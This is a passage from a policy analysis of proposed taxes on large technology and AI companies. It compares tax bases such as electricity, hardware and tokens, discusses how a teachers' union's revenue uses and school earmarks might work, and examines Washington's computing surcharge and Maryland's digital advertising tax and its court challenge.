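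The Virginia tax covers data centers whether or not they run AI. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) defines a data center as a facility whose main services are to "centralize the storage, management, and processing of digital data", which includes buildings that hold hospital records or streaming video. Limiting the tax to AI would require measuring how much of each building's work is AI. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson describe a Senate bill that treats a facility as an AI data center if it uses at least 20 percent of its capacity for AI, but doesn't explain how to calculate that share. To estimate the bill's revenue, they had to assume that between 35 and 70 percent of data centers would meet the threshold.

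A government could instead tax a data center's gross receipts, everything it takes in before expenses. Receipts are harder to hide than profit, and an operator owes the tax even in a year when it loses money. The drawback is that the same rate takes a larger share of profit from companies with lower profit margins. If an operator takes in $100 million and keeps $10 million, a 4 percent tax on receipts costs $4 million, or 40 percent of its profit. If it keeps only $2 million, the tax is twice its profit. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes on investment, use those percentages to argue against taxing receipts. Their arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the operator can't raise its prices, which it probably can if all its competitors owe the same tax.

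### Hardware

A hardware tax could work like a sales tax. The buyer of a server or chip would owe a percentage of the price, and the seller would collect it and send it to the government. For chips from abroad, customs officers could collect it from the importer.

Wingfield reports that data center operators in Virginia made $33.2 billion of tax-exempt purchases of equipment and software in fiscal 2025. At Firm A's hypothetical rate of 2 percent, those purchases would have raised $664 million, slightly more than the limit on the state's electricity tax. But an operator buys a server once and may run it for years, so this revenue would fall sharply if companies stopped expanding, even though their existing computers would still be running. A government that used the money for teachers' salaries would then have to find it elsewhere.

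One way to steady the revenue is to tax companies each year on the hardware they own. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht borrows Korinek and Lockwood's distinction between a tax on the stock of chips and data centers and a tax on the flow of computing they produce. A tax on the stock costs the same whether the machines are busy or idle, while a tax on the flow rises with use.

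Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing the hardware in either form for now. They compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, because it would discourage investment in something many other industries need. Their objection is strongest against a high rate. A 2 percent tax would add $1.6 billion to the cost of an $80 billion program, which might change a few marginal projects but would hardly end the boom. A state that exempts this hardware from ordinary sales tax could end the exemption instead.

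A company can avoid a hardware tax by putting its computers in another country and serving American customers over the internet, or by buying the hardware before the law takes effect. Alphabet and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, which have no ordinary sale price to tax. A tax on purchases would therefore fall more heavily on companies that buy from Nvidia than on those that design their own chips, unless the law assigned a value to those chips.

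Who bears the tax depends partly on how scarce chips are. If chip makers can't increase production, a tax on purchases reduces what sellers receive, because buyers will pay only so much in total, including the tax. Nvidia could then bear much of a tax that legally falls on its customers. If chip makers can increase production, buyers and the people who use their services bear more of the tax.

### Data processing

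A tax on data processing needs a unit, and most proposals use tokens. One bill in Congress would tie the rate per token to the unemployment rate. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, proposes a percentage of what the customer pays instead of a fixed charge. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10 percent, the AI company sends the government 10 cents.

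A fixed charge per token is heaviest, in proportion to price, on the cheap models that a school or small business is most likely to use. Ten cents per million tokens adds 5 percent to the price of a model that costs $2 per million and 50 percent to one that costs 20 cents. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem, but it raises nothing from a free chatbot, which may process trillions of tokens and make money from advertising.

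Tokens are also a strange unit to tax, because the companies define them. Wamhoff and colleagues explain that the same prompt can produce different counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that a company can change its method at any time. Suppose Firm B changes its method so that each token holds a quarter more text. Its 5 quadrillion tokens become 4 quadrillion and its tax falls from $500 million to $400 million, though its models do the same work. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, made the general objection in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, saying that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble."

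Taxing a percentage of the bill removes much of this problem, since a company that counts fewer tokens will presumably charge more for each. Companies could still file false reports. Irwin and colleagues imagine an AI company that tells its customers one number and the tax authority a smaller one. It could also run a cheaper model than the one it claims to sell. Many models generate hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and an outsider can't easily count those.

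Irwin and colleagues propose a remedy with three stages. First, the cloud company that runs the model keeps its own record of tokens, and the tax authority compares that record with the AI company's report. If the count is still in doubt, the authority charges a standard amount based on the average for that type of model. As a last resort, the law requires the AI company to let auditors inspect how the model generates its output. They concede that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so only the inspection would work today, and companies would resist it to protect their trade secrets. The cloud company's record also would not be independent when Google or Microsoft runs its own models in its own data centers, because the same company would keep the record and owe the tax.

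Some AI work involves no sale of tokens. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on customers' use would not cover training, the computing used to build a model. The tax also gives large customers a reason to run their own models. A bank could run a free model on its own computers, where no AI company would count or bill the tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments might one day keep a registry of advanced chips to find such users, though enforcing a sales tax this way would require a lot of surveillance.

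Taxing the purchase of computing time would cover training as well as use. A company that rents servers would pay a percentage of the rent. But this would reverse the union's intention in the worked example. If Firm B spent $20 billion on rented computers, a 1 percent tax would cost it $200 million, while Firm A, which owns its data centers and rents nothing, would pay nothing. To include Firm A, the law would have to tax the computing a company does for itself. That computing has no price, so the tax would have to be a set amount per hour or per calculation.

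A weakness of taxing calculations is that the tax can fall even when a model replaces just as much human work. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer finds a way to do this with half the calculations, the tax on calculations halves, while a tax per token stays the same.

One advantage of taxing tokens rather than electricity or hardware is that a company can't avoid the tax by running its model abroad, provided the law taxes tokens where the customer is. A company can move its data center to another country more easily than it can move its customers.

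### Large-scale automation systems

The tax on "large-scale automation systems" is the least developed item in the AFT resolution. The resolution does not define these systems or state whether the tax would depend on their price, their output or the number of people they replace.

Counting the people replaced would have the same problems as a layoff tax. Wamhoff and colleagues add that a new company may never employ the people its older competitor replaced. If the tax depends on a fall in payroll, only the older company would pay. Congress could instead list the kinds of work that people should do and tax any company that uses machines for them, but lawmakers would struggle to agree on the list and would have to revise it constantly.

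A tax on the price of the equipment would be easier to administer. The owner, usually the employer, would pay it. "Large-scale" would then need a threshold, and a company could stay below it by buying five small systems instead of one large one. The tax would also apply equally to a machine that replaces workers and one that does a job too dangerous for people.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing the services robots provide to consumers. A customer who orders a robotic delivery would pay a tax on it, much like a sales tax on a meal. This avoids taxing the company's investment, but it openly charges consumers and doesn't cover factory robots that don't serve customers directly. None of these versions is especially suited to a tax on Big Tech, because most of the robots' owners would be in other industries.

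### How much companies can pass on

Taxes on electricity, hardware and tokens all raise the cost of providing a service, and companies will try to pass that cost on to their customers. How much they can pass on depends largely on whether their competitors owe the same tax. If every provider owes it, all of them can raise prices, and few customers will find a cheaper alternative. If some providers are exempt, those that owe the tax have to absorb more of it or lose business.

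Limiting the tax to the largest companies would make it harder for them to pass it on to customers, because smaller rivals and free downloadable models would hold prices down. The union has not made this argument. The limit would also push customers toward untaxed rivals, and revenue would shrink as those customers left. Both effects would be weak where the large companies have a product that nobody else can match.

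Gordon and Patel describe a related trade-off. A tax on AI raises dependable revenue only if people keep using AI much as before, so a tax high enough to make them use much less would destroy its own base. The worked example suggests that modest rates would raise revenue without reducing use much. A hypothetical bank has 100,000 employees, each of whom uses a million tokens on each of 250 working days. At 10 cents per million, the full tax on those tokens is $2.5 million a year. If AI lets the bank leave 1,000 jobs unfilled at $60,000 each, it saves $60 million in wages. The tax would raise some money to help displaced workers, but it would hardly affect the bank's decision to leave those jobs unfilled.

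The cost to schools would be small as well. If each of a district's 50,000 students used 10 million tokens a year and the AI company passed on the whole tax, the district would pay an extra $50,000, or $1 per student. The cost would matter more if lawmakers set a much higher rate.

Economists disagree about whether business customers should pay the tax. Korinek and Lockwood would tax a consumer's chatbot but exempt AI that companies use to make other things. Otherwise, the price of one product would include separate taxes on the AI used to design a part, schedule the factory and run the shop. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt business use. Faivre and Cen, however, consider taxing business use when the purpose is to deal with lost jobs, because that use is what displaces workers.

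A government that wants to raise revenue with little damage to growth should exempt business use. But then the bank in the example would pay nothing and families who use a chatbot for homework would pay instead, which is close to the opposite of what Weingarten proposed. A legislature that follows the union's reasoning would have to tax business use and accept that some costs would pile up.

### Which companies count as Big Tech

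Sparks raised the question of whether only AI developers would pay. The answer depends on how a law defines who is taxed. It could use a company's total revenue, its AI sales or the amount of AI it runs. The table applies an invented threshold for each measure to four real companies, as well as to a bank with $60 billion in revenue that automates its own work and a nonprofit tutoring service.

| | Total revenue above $150 billion | AI sales above $5 billion | More than 10 trillion tokens a year |
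|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Only if chips count | Probably, through its own staff |
| Apple | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| Bank | No | No | Yes |
| Tutoring service | No | No | No |

Total revenue is the easiest test to apply, because public companies publish audited figures. It also comes closest to what most people mean by Big Tech. But it excludes OpenAI, the company that many voters probably think of first, and it includes Apple, which earns most of its money from phones and other devices. A revenue test alone would also include Walmart, so the law would need a list of technology industries and a ruling on whether Amazon is a technology company or a retailer.

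A tax on companies that sell AI would cover OpenAI. Whether it covered Nvidia, the company that has profited most visibly from the boom, would depend on how AI sales were defined. Nvidia would be exempt if the term meant only models and services. Microsoft sells some AI features as part of its office software, and would have to decide how much of a subscription is for AI. Apple includes many of its AI features with its devices at no extra charge. A tax that depended on AI sales would encourage more companies to bundle AI with other products and describe it as free.

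A test based on activity would cover any company that uses AI, including the bank, which sells none. If the bank buys its tokens from OpenAI, the law would have to count them for only one of the two companies, or it would tax the same work twice. Some of Apple's AI runs on customers' own phones, where its use is hard to measure. The test would also miss most of Nvidia's role in AI, because it would count the AI that Nvidia's engineers use but not the chips Nvidia sells to run other companies' AI.

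The tutoring service stays below all three thresholds only because they are high. Suppose it serves a million students, each of whom uses 10,000 tokens on each of 180 school days. Without a threshold, it would owe $180,000 on those 1.8 trillion tokens. Charities generally pay no income tax on their main work, so an earnings tax would not affect the service, but a token tax would unless lawmakers exempted it. Even with an exemption, it could still pay higher prices if it bought its AI from a taxed company that charged every customer the same.

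Limiting the tax to "AI developers" would also require deciding who counts as a developer. Faivre and Cen ask whether the term covers a company that takes someone else's model and trains it a little further, and whether it matters that the original was free to download. Almost every company that builds a product on a model makes some adjustment of this kind. Faivre and Cen suggest an unusual solution, which is to tax any company that markets itself as selling AI. This might discourage companies from exaggerating, but it would probably also lead many of them to drop the word "AI" from their marketing.

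Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If a company with $151 billion in revenue owes 3 percent of its whole profit and a company with $149 billion owes nothing, the smaller one has a strong incentive to stop growing or split in two. Lawmakers can remove most of that incentive by counting companies under common ownership as one and phasing in the tax above the threshold.

No single test identifies the group the union seems to have in mind, which includes both the profitable giants and the AI developers that lose money. A law could combine two tests. Technology companies above the revenue threshold would owe a percentage of their profit, and companies above the AI sales threshold would owe at least a small percentage of those sales, even in years when they lose money. Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI would then all pay something, while the bank and the tutoring service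 would owe nothing directly. However, including OpenAI this way means that part of the tax would no longer depend on profit, and OpenAI's customers would probably bear some of it.

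## Deciding what the money pays for

A legislature that has settled who pays must still decide how to spend the money. In May, the AFT's stated purpose for the tax was to make up for the harm AI does to families. The AFT didn't add schools until July.

### The purpose in May

The mistake is understandable, because the president of a teachers' union proposed the tax in a speech about classrooms, right after asking for more school funding. The next day, the blog Big Education Ape (2026) said the tax would "fund public education" as well as offset the disruption from automation.

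The plan treats school funding and the tax as separate demands. In point nine, Weingarten asked the states and the federal government to reverse years of "disinvestment" in schools and to stop AI and publicly funded vouchers for private school tuition from draining school budgets further. She did not mention the tax there. On the day of the speech, Sparks described the tax revenue as money for "mitigating AI-related job disruption". Weingarten's union wrote on the plan's web page, "If Big Tech profits from disruption, Big Tech helps pay for it."

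That principle would allow many uses of the money that don't fund schools. Weingarten spoke of displaced workers, retirees with high energy bills, and ordinary people whose taxes would "soar to keep people out of destitution". A government could help the workers through retraining or longer unemployment benefits, and the retirees through credits on their utility bills. To relieve the taxpayers, it could put the revenue into its general budget and keep paying for its existing safety net.

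Even help for workers needs a careful definition, because a program open only to people who had lost a job would exclude graduates who never found one.

### The July list

In July the AFT delegates voted to direct the revenue toward eight uses, in this order:

1. Public education
2. Workforce retraining and transition programs
3. Pension protections
4. Health care
5. Affordable housing
6. Climate mitigation
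7. Modern infrastructure
8. Support for workers and communities that technological change has disrupted

The delegates did not set a share of the money for any of these uses, so a legislature could spend 90 percent of the revenue on schools, or 1 percent, and claim to have followed the resolution.

Retraining and support for disrupted workers continue the aim of the May speech, and climate mitigation addresses the speech's complaints about the environment. The other uses are less closely tied to AI, though some match the interests of the union's members outside schools. The long list makes more sense if the tax is the public's share of the gains from AI, because the public can spend its share on whatever it needs. The list is harder to defend as compensation for harm from AI, since a new bridge, for example, does little for an insurance clerk who can't find work.

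The delegates did suggest one connection between schools and damage when they listed "educational" costs among those that companies push onto others. They did not say what these costs were or how large, so a drafter who wanted to justify the school money as compensation would have to identify and estimate them.

Another part of the resolution is more useful to a drafter. The delegates wanted public investment in education to go to smaller classes, mental health support, libraries, the arts, career training, hands-on learning and community schools, which offer services such as health care on site. These were to come before "unproven or harmful AI technologies". The delegates meant education spending in general, but the same condition on the tax revenue would prevent schools from spending it on AI software and so returning it to the companies that paid the tax.

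### Whether the tax could pay for research

Particle.news' *AFT President Unveils 10-Point Plan to Limit Screens and Student-Facing AI* and Ground News' *AFT President Urges Bans on Screens, Student-Facing AI for Youngest Learners*, two short news summaries, gave some readers a different idea of the tax by reporting that it would fund independent research.

Weingarten had instead suggested paying for the research consortium in point eight with "pooled public and philanthropic funding" or giving the job to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the federal Education Department. In July, the delegates repeated her ban on industry money, calling for a consortium "free from corporate influence or industry funding".

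The summaries nonetheless contained a possible solution to a real problem, since the consortium has no obvious funder. Weingarten complained that the Trump administration had refused to distribute $289 million that Congress had appropriated for education research. Jones and Beam asked who would pay for independent research once neither federal money nor technology companies' money was an option. A tax that raised $1 billion a year could replace the $289 million and leave more than $700 million for other uses.

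This could break the union's rule, depending on how strictly one reads it. If Congress taxed Microsoft and reserved the revenue for studies of AI in schools, Microsoft would be paying for research on its own products, and the July phrase "industry funding" could cover that. But such a rule is meant to keep companies from influencing the results, and a taxpayer has much less influence than a donor. A donor chooses which researchers to support, can attach conditions, and can stop giving after an unwelcome finding. A company that owes a tax has to pay it regardless of what the researchers find, and a public body decides who gets the grants.

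A very strict reading would also rule out the public funding that Weingarten asked for, because technology companies already pay some of the taxes that fund federal research. Hardly anyone calls that research industry-funded. Her other suggestion, philanthropy, may be riskier than a tax. A foundation built on a technology fortune can choose its projects just as a corporate donor can, and it may still hold the company's shares.

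A tax would still leave the consortium open to influence. If its budget were a fixed percentage of the tax revenue, it would rise and fall with AI companies' success, giving the researchers a small stake in how well the industry did. Companies could also lobby Congress to cut the tax or the research budget after a damaging report. Weingarten wanted the consortium to be independent of politics as well as industry, but political independence is difficult if its money depends on an annual vote or on an administration's willingness to release it.

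A drafter could deal with most of this by paying the tax into the general budget, giving the consortium a fixed sum for several years, and keeping company representatives off the board that awards grants. Tax-funded research would then fit the purpose of the union's rule. The union should still reword the rule, perhaps to ban "voluntary industry funding", because critics could quote the July text against it.

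### How far $1 billion would go

Research is cheap compared with running schools. *Rankings of the States 2025 and Estimates of School Statistics 2026* (2026), from the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, puts public school enrollment at 48.4 million in fall 2025. It puts current spending, which includes salaries and other running costs but not construction or debt, at $18,870 per pupil for the 2025–26 school year. The federal enrollment count is slightly higher, at 49.3 million in 2024–25, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. On either count, $1 billion comes to between $20 and $21 per pupil. That is about a tenth of 1 percent of what schools already spend, or enough to run them for about a fifth of one day in a 180-day school year.

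The table divides the same $1 billion in other ways. The row on displaced workers uses Goldman Sachs' figure of 25,000 jobs replaced each month.

| If the whole $1 billion went to | It would come to |
|---|---|
| Every public school pupil | About $21 each |
| Every public school teacher | About $310 each |
| Every operating school district, in equal amounts | About $63,000 each |
| Title I, the federal program for disadvantaged students | About 6 percent more than it spent in 2023–24 |
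| One worker for each job AI replaces in a year | About $3,300 each |

The $63,000 for a district is less than the average teacher's salary, which the National Education Association estimates at $76,552, but $3,300 would pay for a short course or several weeks' rent for a displaced worker. If the tax is modest, the May purpose is the better use of the revenue because the money would go to a much smaller group. Dividing the revenue equally among all eight July uses would leave schools with $125 million, or about $2.60 per pupil.

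Raising schools' current spending by 1 percent would take about $9 billion a year. The House bill on data centers' electricity is projected to raise $1.76 billion a year, or $36 per pupil if schools received all of it. At the other extreme, the $75 billion in federal tax breaks that five technology companies received in 2025 equals about $1,550 per pupil. The union has not set a rate, so it cannot say where in that range its proposal lies.

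Federal pandemic aid to schools gives another sense of scale. It came to $42 billion in 2023–24, according to the official federal figures in *Revenues and Expenditures for Public Elementary and Secondary Education* (Moore and Nelson, 2026). That was about $850 per pupil, but only 4 percent of the schools' revenue.

A smaller tax could still make a difference if lawmakers directed the money to the poorest schools. In point nine, Weingarten asked for money to "level the playing field", and Title I is an existing way to do that. A 6 percent increase in Title I funding would be noticeable at the schools that rely on it, while an extra $21 per pupil would barely change a wealthy suburb's school budget.

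### The claim about 42 states

To show that schools needed more money, Weingarten said in the speech that 42 states devote a smaller share of their economies to public schools than they did in 2006. She gave no source, but the figure matches an annual report by Bruce Baker of the University of Miami, Matthew Di Carlo of the Albert Shanker Institute and Mark Weber of Rutgers University. The institute released the latest edition on March 10, 2026. Weingarten is president of the institute's board, according to its announcement of the findings, *States pull back despite evidence that “money matters”*.

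The report measures fiscal effort, which is state and local school funding divided by the size of the state's economy. *Is Your State Shortchanging Public Schools?* (2026), a newsletter from the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, gives the national figures. Effort fell from 3.59 percent in 2006 to 3.13 percent in 2023, a drop of about 13 percent. If every state had kept up its 2006 effort from 2016 to 2023, schools would have had $575 billion more, roughly a tenth of what they received from state and local sources over those years.

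Earlier editions suggest that the decline has spread. Route Fifty's *How K-12 Spending Has Slipped as a Share of State Economic Output* (2021) reported that 37 states had lower effort in about 2018–19 than in the years before the 2007–09 recession. Public News Service (2024) reported that the count was 39 by January 2024.

Weingarten therefore described the finding correctly, although she used the present tense for data that end in 2023. The count may have changed since then. Moore and Nelson found that, after inflation, state funding for schools rose by 3.8 percent and local funding by 3.6 percent in 2023–24.

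School funding can grow while its share of a state's economy shrinks, so a listener could easily mistake a smaller share for less money. If a state's economy grows by 30 percent and its school funding by 20 percent, its effort falls by about 8 percent even though its schools have more to spend. Something like this has happened nationally. The National Education Association estimates that current spending per pupil rose by 14.3 percent after inflation between 2016–17 and 2025–26. Falling enrollment explains part of the increase, but total current spending also grew, by 10.2 percent. K-12 Dive misdescribed the measure when it reported that the 42 states were giving schools a smaller portion of their "total funding", which refers to state budgets rather than state economies.

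"Disinvestment" is thus a fair description of states' school spending relative to their wealth, but it is misleading if it suggests that schools have less money than before. The union can reply that schools have to compete for staff with other employers in a growing economy. Teachers' average pay fell by an estimated 4.6 percent after inflation over the same decade, even as spending per pupil rose, so a teacher could reasonably feel that schools were falling behind.

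The finding makes a stronger case for point nine than for the tech tax. The $575 billion gap averages $72 billion a year, and a $1 billion tax would close less than 2 percent of that yearly amount. The gap comes from decisions by state governments. According to NEPC, schools in six states (Hawaii, Arizona, Indiana, Florida, Michigan and Idaho) would have had at least 20 percent more money if effort had returned to its pre-recession level. A new federal tax would not change those states' decisions and could make it easier for them to keep effort low.

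### How an earmark can fail

The usual way to guarantee schools a share of a tax is an earmark, which Washington and Maryland lawmakers have both used for taxes on technology companies. An earmark controls only where the new money goes, so lawmakers can give schools a dollar from the new tax and take away a dollar that schools would otherwise have received from general revenue.

They can do this without openly cutting their own school spending. Suppose a state spends $10 billion of its own money on schools and would normally raise that to $10.4 billion next year. A tech tax then brings in $500 million for schools, and the legislature keeps its own contribution at $10 billion. Schools receive $10.5 billion, and the governor can truthfully announce that every dollar of the tax went to education and that school funding rose by $500 million. But schools have only $100 million more than they would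 have had without the tax, and the state can use the other $400 million for roads or a tax cut.

State lotteries are the best-known test of whether earmarking money for schools raises school spending, because many states promised voters that the profits would go to schools. Economists compare changes in spending across states with and without such lotteries, allowing for differences in income and enrollment, because school spending usually rises even without a lottery. They have generally found that a dollar of lottery profit reserved for schools raises school spending by less than a dollar, though estimates of the shortfall vary. The comparison is imperfect because a state may adopt a lottery when its budget is already in trouble, which would hold down school spending with or without an earmark.

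A federal tech tax would face the same risk on a larger scale. Moore and Nelson found that states and local governments provided 88.3 percent of school revenue in 2023–24, so Congress would be adding a small amount to budgets they control. If states held back 40 cents for each federal dollar, the $21 per pupil would fall to about $12.

Congress could make the money conditional on states keeping up their own spending. A rule against spending less than last year would not have helped in the example, because the state spent exactly the same amount. A rule based on fiscal effort would work better. If the state's economy grew by 4 percent, the state would have to raise its own contribution to $10.4 billion to keep its effort steady, and schools would gain the full $500 million. In a recession, however, the state could cut school funding as its economy shrank and still comply.

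Baker, Di Carlo and Weber recommend distributing federal school money according to effort as well as need. NEPC explains that states such as South Carolina and New Mexico, which spend a relatively large share of small economies on schools, would receive more. Arizona, Florida, Idaho, Nevada, North Carolina, Tennessee and Texas would receive less per pupil than those states. This would give a legislature a reason not to replace its own school funding with revenue from the tax, but children would be harmed if it did so anyway. According to the Albert Shanker Institute, about two-thirds of the students in the country's most underfunded districts live in ten states, including Florida, Nevada, North Carolina and Texas.

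The AFT might not mind if a state used some of the tax revenue to replace its existing school funding. The freed money may pay for public hospitals or state agencies, where many of the union's other members work, and the July list includes health care and infrastructure. A legislator who presents the tax to voters as money for schools has less freedom to allow this. Keeping that promise requires a rule about the state's own spending, in the same bill as the earmark, and a published estimate of what schools would have received without the tax.

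## Two state taxes on technology companies that fund education

Washington State and Maryland both tax large technology companies and set aside revenue from the tax for education. Washington has collected its tax since 2020 and raised it sharply in 2026. Maryland's tax has brought in more than half a billion dollars, but the state has held the money back because of lawsuits. A state tribunal ruled the tax illegal in August 2026.

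### Washington's surcharge on large computing companies

Washington taxes businesses on their gross income, with few deductions for costs, instead of charging an ordinary corporate income tax. The education surcharge is added to that tax. According to the Washington Department of Revenue's *Select advanced computing businesses*, a company owes the surcharge if it belongs to a corporate group that took in more than $25 billion worldwide in the previous year and at least one member does "advanced computing". That term covers software and hardware design, cloud computing, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks.

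The definition is broad. It includes companies that write their own software or pay someone else to write it, and few groups with $25 billion in revenue do neither. Lawmakers therefore had to exclude companies whose main business is banking, mobile phone service or wired networks, and to exempt hospitals and some clinics. The Washington Research Council's *Who pays the advanced computing surcharge?* cites state data showing that 50 taxpayers pay the surcharge. That is a small number for a state tax, but more companies than most people would call Big Tech. A drafter who wanted to tax only the technology industry could require computing to be the group's main business.

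The legislature's first version, from 2019, was wider still. It had three tiers, one of which raised the ordinary 1.5 percent tax to 1.8 percent for businesses in a range of services, according to the Sales Tax Institute's *Washington Enacts B&O Tax Surcharge on Services*. Lawmakers overhauled it the next year so that, from April 2020, the surcharge applied only to the large computing groups. The rate was 1.22 percent of their gross income in the state's general category for services, capped at $9 million a year per group. A 2025 law, H.B. 2081, raised the rate to 7.5 percent and the cap to $75 million starting January 1, 2026, according to Grant Thornton, an accounting firm.

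| A group's taxable service income in Washington | Yearly surcharge through 2025 | Yearly surcharge from 2026 | New surcharge as a share of that income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2.4 million | $15 million | 7.5% |
| $1 billion | $9 million | $75 million | 7.5% |
| $10 billion | $9 million | $75 million | 0.75% |

Because of the cap, the companies with the most business in the state pay the smallest share of their in-state income. For a company below the cap with a 15 percent profit margin, the 7.5 percent tax on gross income equals half its profit. A group that exceeds the $25 billion threshold by a dollar can owe up to $75 million the next year.

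The cap makes the revenue steadier. A group with $10 billion of taxable income could lose nine-tenths of it and still owe $75 million. But the state gains nothing when such a group grows, and with so few taxpayers, revenue would change noticeably if one large company left or split up. Under the old cap, fifty groups could have owed at most $450 million a year in total, and only if every one had about $738 million of taxable income in the state, which is unlikely. Under the current cap, fifty groups could owe at most $3.75 billion a year.

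Under the old rate, the money went into the state's Workforce Education Investment Account, according to an analysis by the Washington State Legislature. The Research Council says the account may fund college programs, operations and pay, state student aid, and workforce development. Its list does not mention primary or secondary schools, so these uses are closer to the retraining on the AFT's July list than to the AFT's first item, public education as most voters understand it.

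A separate 2025 bill, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 1839*, would have abolished the $9 million cap. The extra money would have extended college grants to families earning 70 percent of the median income, trained more teachers, added places for in-state students and paid students who do scientific research. The legislature raised the cap instead.

The tax had some support in the industry. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly called for a surcharge on large technology employers, including his own, to pay for higher education. A company that hires thousands of programmers benefits from a tax that trains more of them, and $9 million is a trivial sum for Microsoft. A drafter could seek similar support by funding training that the companies value, but they would gain much less from smaller elementary school classes. A company willing to pay $9 million may also not be willing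 to pay $75 million, let alone the "substantial" tax that the AFT's delegates want.

### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

Maryland taxes a narrower activity, the sale of digital advertising, and puts the money toward schools. The legislature passed the tax in 2020, Governor Larry Hogan vetoed it, and lawmakers overrode the veto in 2021. The tax applies to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and at least $1 million from digital ads in Maryland. The state taxes only the Maryland ad revenue, but the rate depends on the company's worldwide revenue. The rates in the table are from the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2020).

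| Worldwide revenue | Rate | Tax on $10 million of Maryland ad revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.5% | $250,000 |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 5% | $500,000 |
| $5 billion to $15 billion | 7.5% | $750,000 |
| More than $15 billion | 10% | $1 million |

State Senate President Bill Ferguson defended the tax in terms similar to Weingarten's. In Maryland Matters' *Digital Ad Tax Debate Continues*, he called it a "fair-share approach" and said multinational companies should contribute "just like the barber shops, the car mechanics, the retailers on Main Street".

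The legislature's analysts estimated that the tax could raise as much as $250 million in its first full year. They multiplied national digital ad sales, which were $107.5 billion in 2018, by Maryland's 1.84 percent share of the US population to get just under $2 billion in Maryland sales. Companies in the 10 percent bracket would make most of those sales, so the tax would raise nearly $200 million before accounting for market growth of more than 15 percent a year. The analysts called this "one set of assumptions" and warned that lawsuits and noncompliance could reduce the total.

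Receipts have been less than half the forecast. The state collected more than $418 million from 2022 through October 2025, according to the Comptroller of Maryland's *Office of the Comptroller Publishes Proposed Regulatory Updates* (2025). *Maryland digital ad tax struck down* (2026), from Avalara, a company that sells tax software, put the total at about $535.5 million through July 2026, or roughly $120 million a year. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from a poor forecast and how much from companies underpaying. The state also narrowed the tax. Lawmakers exempted news organizations and broadcasters in 2021, and in 2025 the comptroller, the state's chief tax collector, limited the tax to ads that are both automated and visual, which excluded audio ads.

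The money goes to a fund for the Blueprint for Maryland's Future, a plan to improve the state's schools. The fund may pay only for early childhood, primary and secondary education, a narrower restriction than Washington's. The analysts expected the Blueprint to need an extra $2.8 billion a year from the state by fiscal 2030. The forecast $250 million from the tax would have covered about 9 percent of that, and actual receipts would cover about 4 percent.

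So far the schools appear to have received nothing from the tax. Avalara and the law firm MSLaw both report that the state has not spent the revenue because of the lawsuits, and MSLaw adds that the state kept the money separate. In 2025, a group of Republican legislators claimed in WMAR's *Appeals court rules Maryland must allow digital ad companies to explain customer* that the state had already spent money it would have to refund, but the Avalara and MSLaw accounts are later and more specific.

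### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

In 2020, the analysts had identified the main legal danger as the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law that bars states and localities from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if the state does not generally impose it on "similar property, goods, services, or information" sold by other means. Maryland has no statewide tax on billboards, newspaper ads or television commercials.

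A state judge struck down the tax on this and other grounds in 2022. The Supreme Court of Maryland (2023) set that ruling aside because the companies that sued had not first used the state's process for tax disputes. Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock TV then sought refunds through that process. They had paid the tax for 2022 and, when the comptroller refused to return the money, they appealed to the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative agency rather than part of the judiciary.

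The outcome depended on the word "similar", which Congress did not define. Maryland argued that digital advertising is a separate business because software chooses who sees each ad, sells the space in milliseconds and measures the result. Two weeks before the hearing, the comptroller issued the guidance that limited the tax to automated, visual ads. The state's expert witness, a marketing professor, would not agree that a horse was similar to a race car, because some travelers want more than to get from one place to another.

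In *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland*, decided on August 14, 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ruled that whether two services are similar depends mainly on their purpose. The purpose of all advertising is to get people to buy or do something, so digital ads are similar to printed ones regardless of how they reach customers. The court rejected the state's test, under which one or two differences in how services operate would make them dissimilar. That test would have left the federal law with little effect, since almost every online service operates differently from its offline equivalent.

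A state tax on AI tokens would raise the same question. Suppose a state taxes an AI tutor but not a human one. Under the Maryland court's approach, a company could argue that the tax discriminates because both tutors exist to teach the child. A 2023 Arizona decision supports the opposite conclusion. The payroll company ADP had replaced manual payroll work with online software. Arizona taxed the software although it had not taxed the manual work. The Arizona court allowed this because the work became taxable when ADP automated it, not when ADP moved it online. The court likened the difference to that between paying someone to wash clothes and paying to use a washing machine.

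That reasoning would suit the AFT, whose complaint about AI is that it automates work. The Maryland court did not reject it, but treated the Arizona case as different because that case compared software with labor rather than two kinds of advertising. A state that taxes AI could strengthen its position by taxing a model the same way whether customers use it over the internet or install it on their own computers. Virginia's tax on data centers' electricity probably carries less risk under this law, because it applies to power use rather than online sales.

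The Maryland court also said it might have reached a different conclusion if lawmakers had put a similar tax on other advertising, or a uniform sales tax on all advertising. Avalara notes that Hawaii and New Mexico generally tax all forms of advertising. But a broader tax has more opponents, including local newspapers and billboard owners, and it no longer singles out technology companies.

### The constitutional claims

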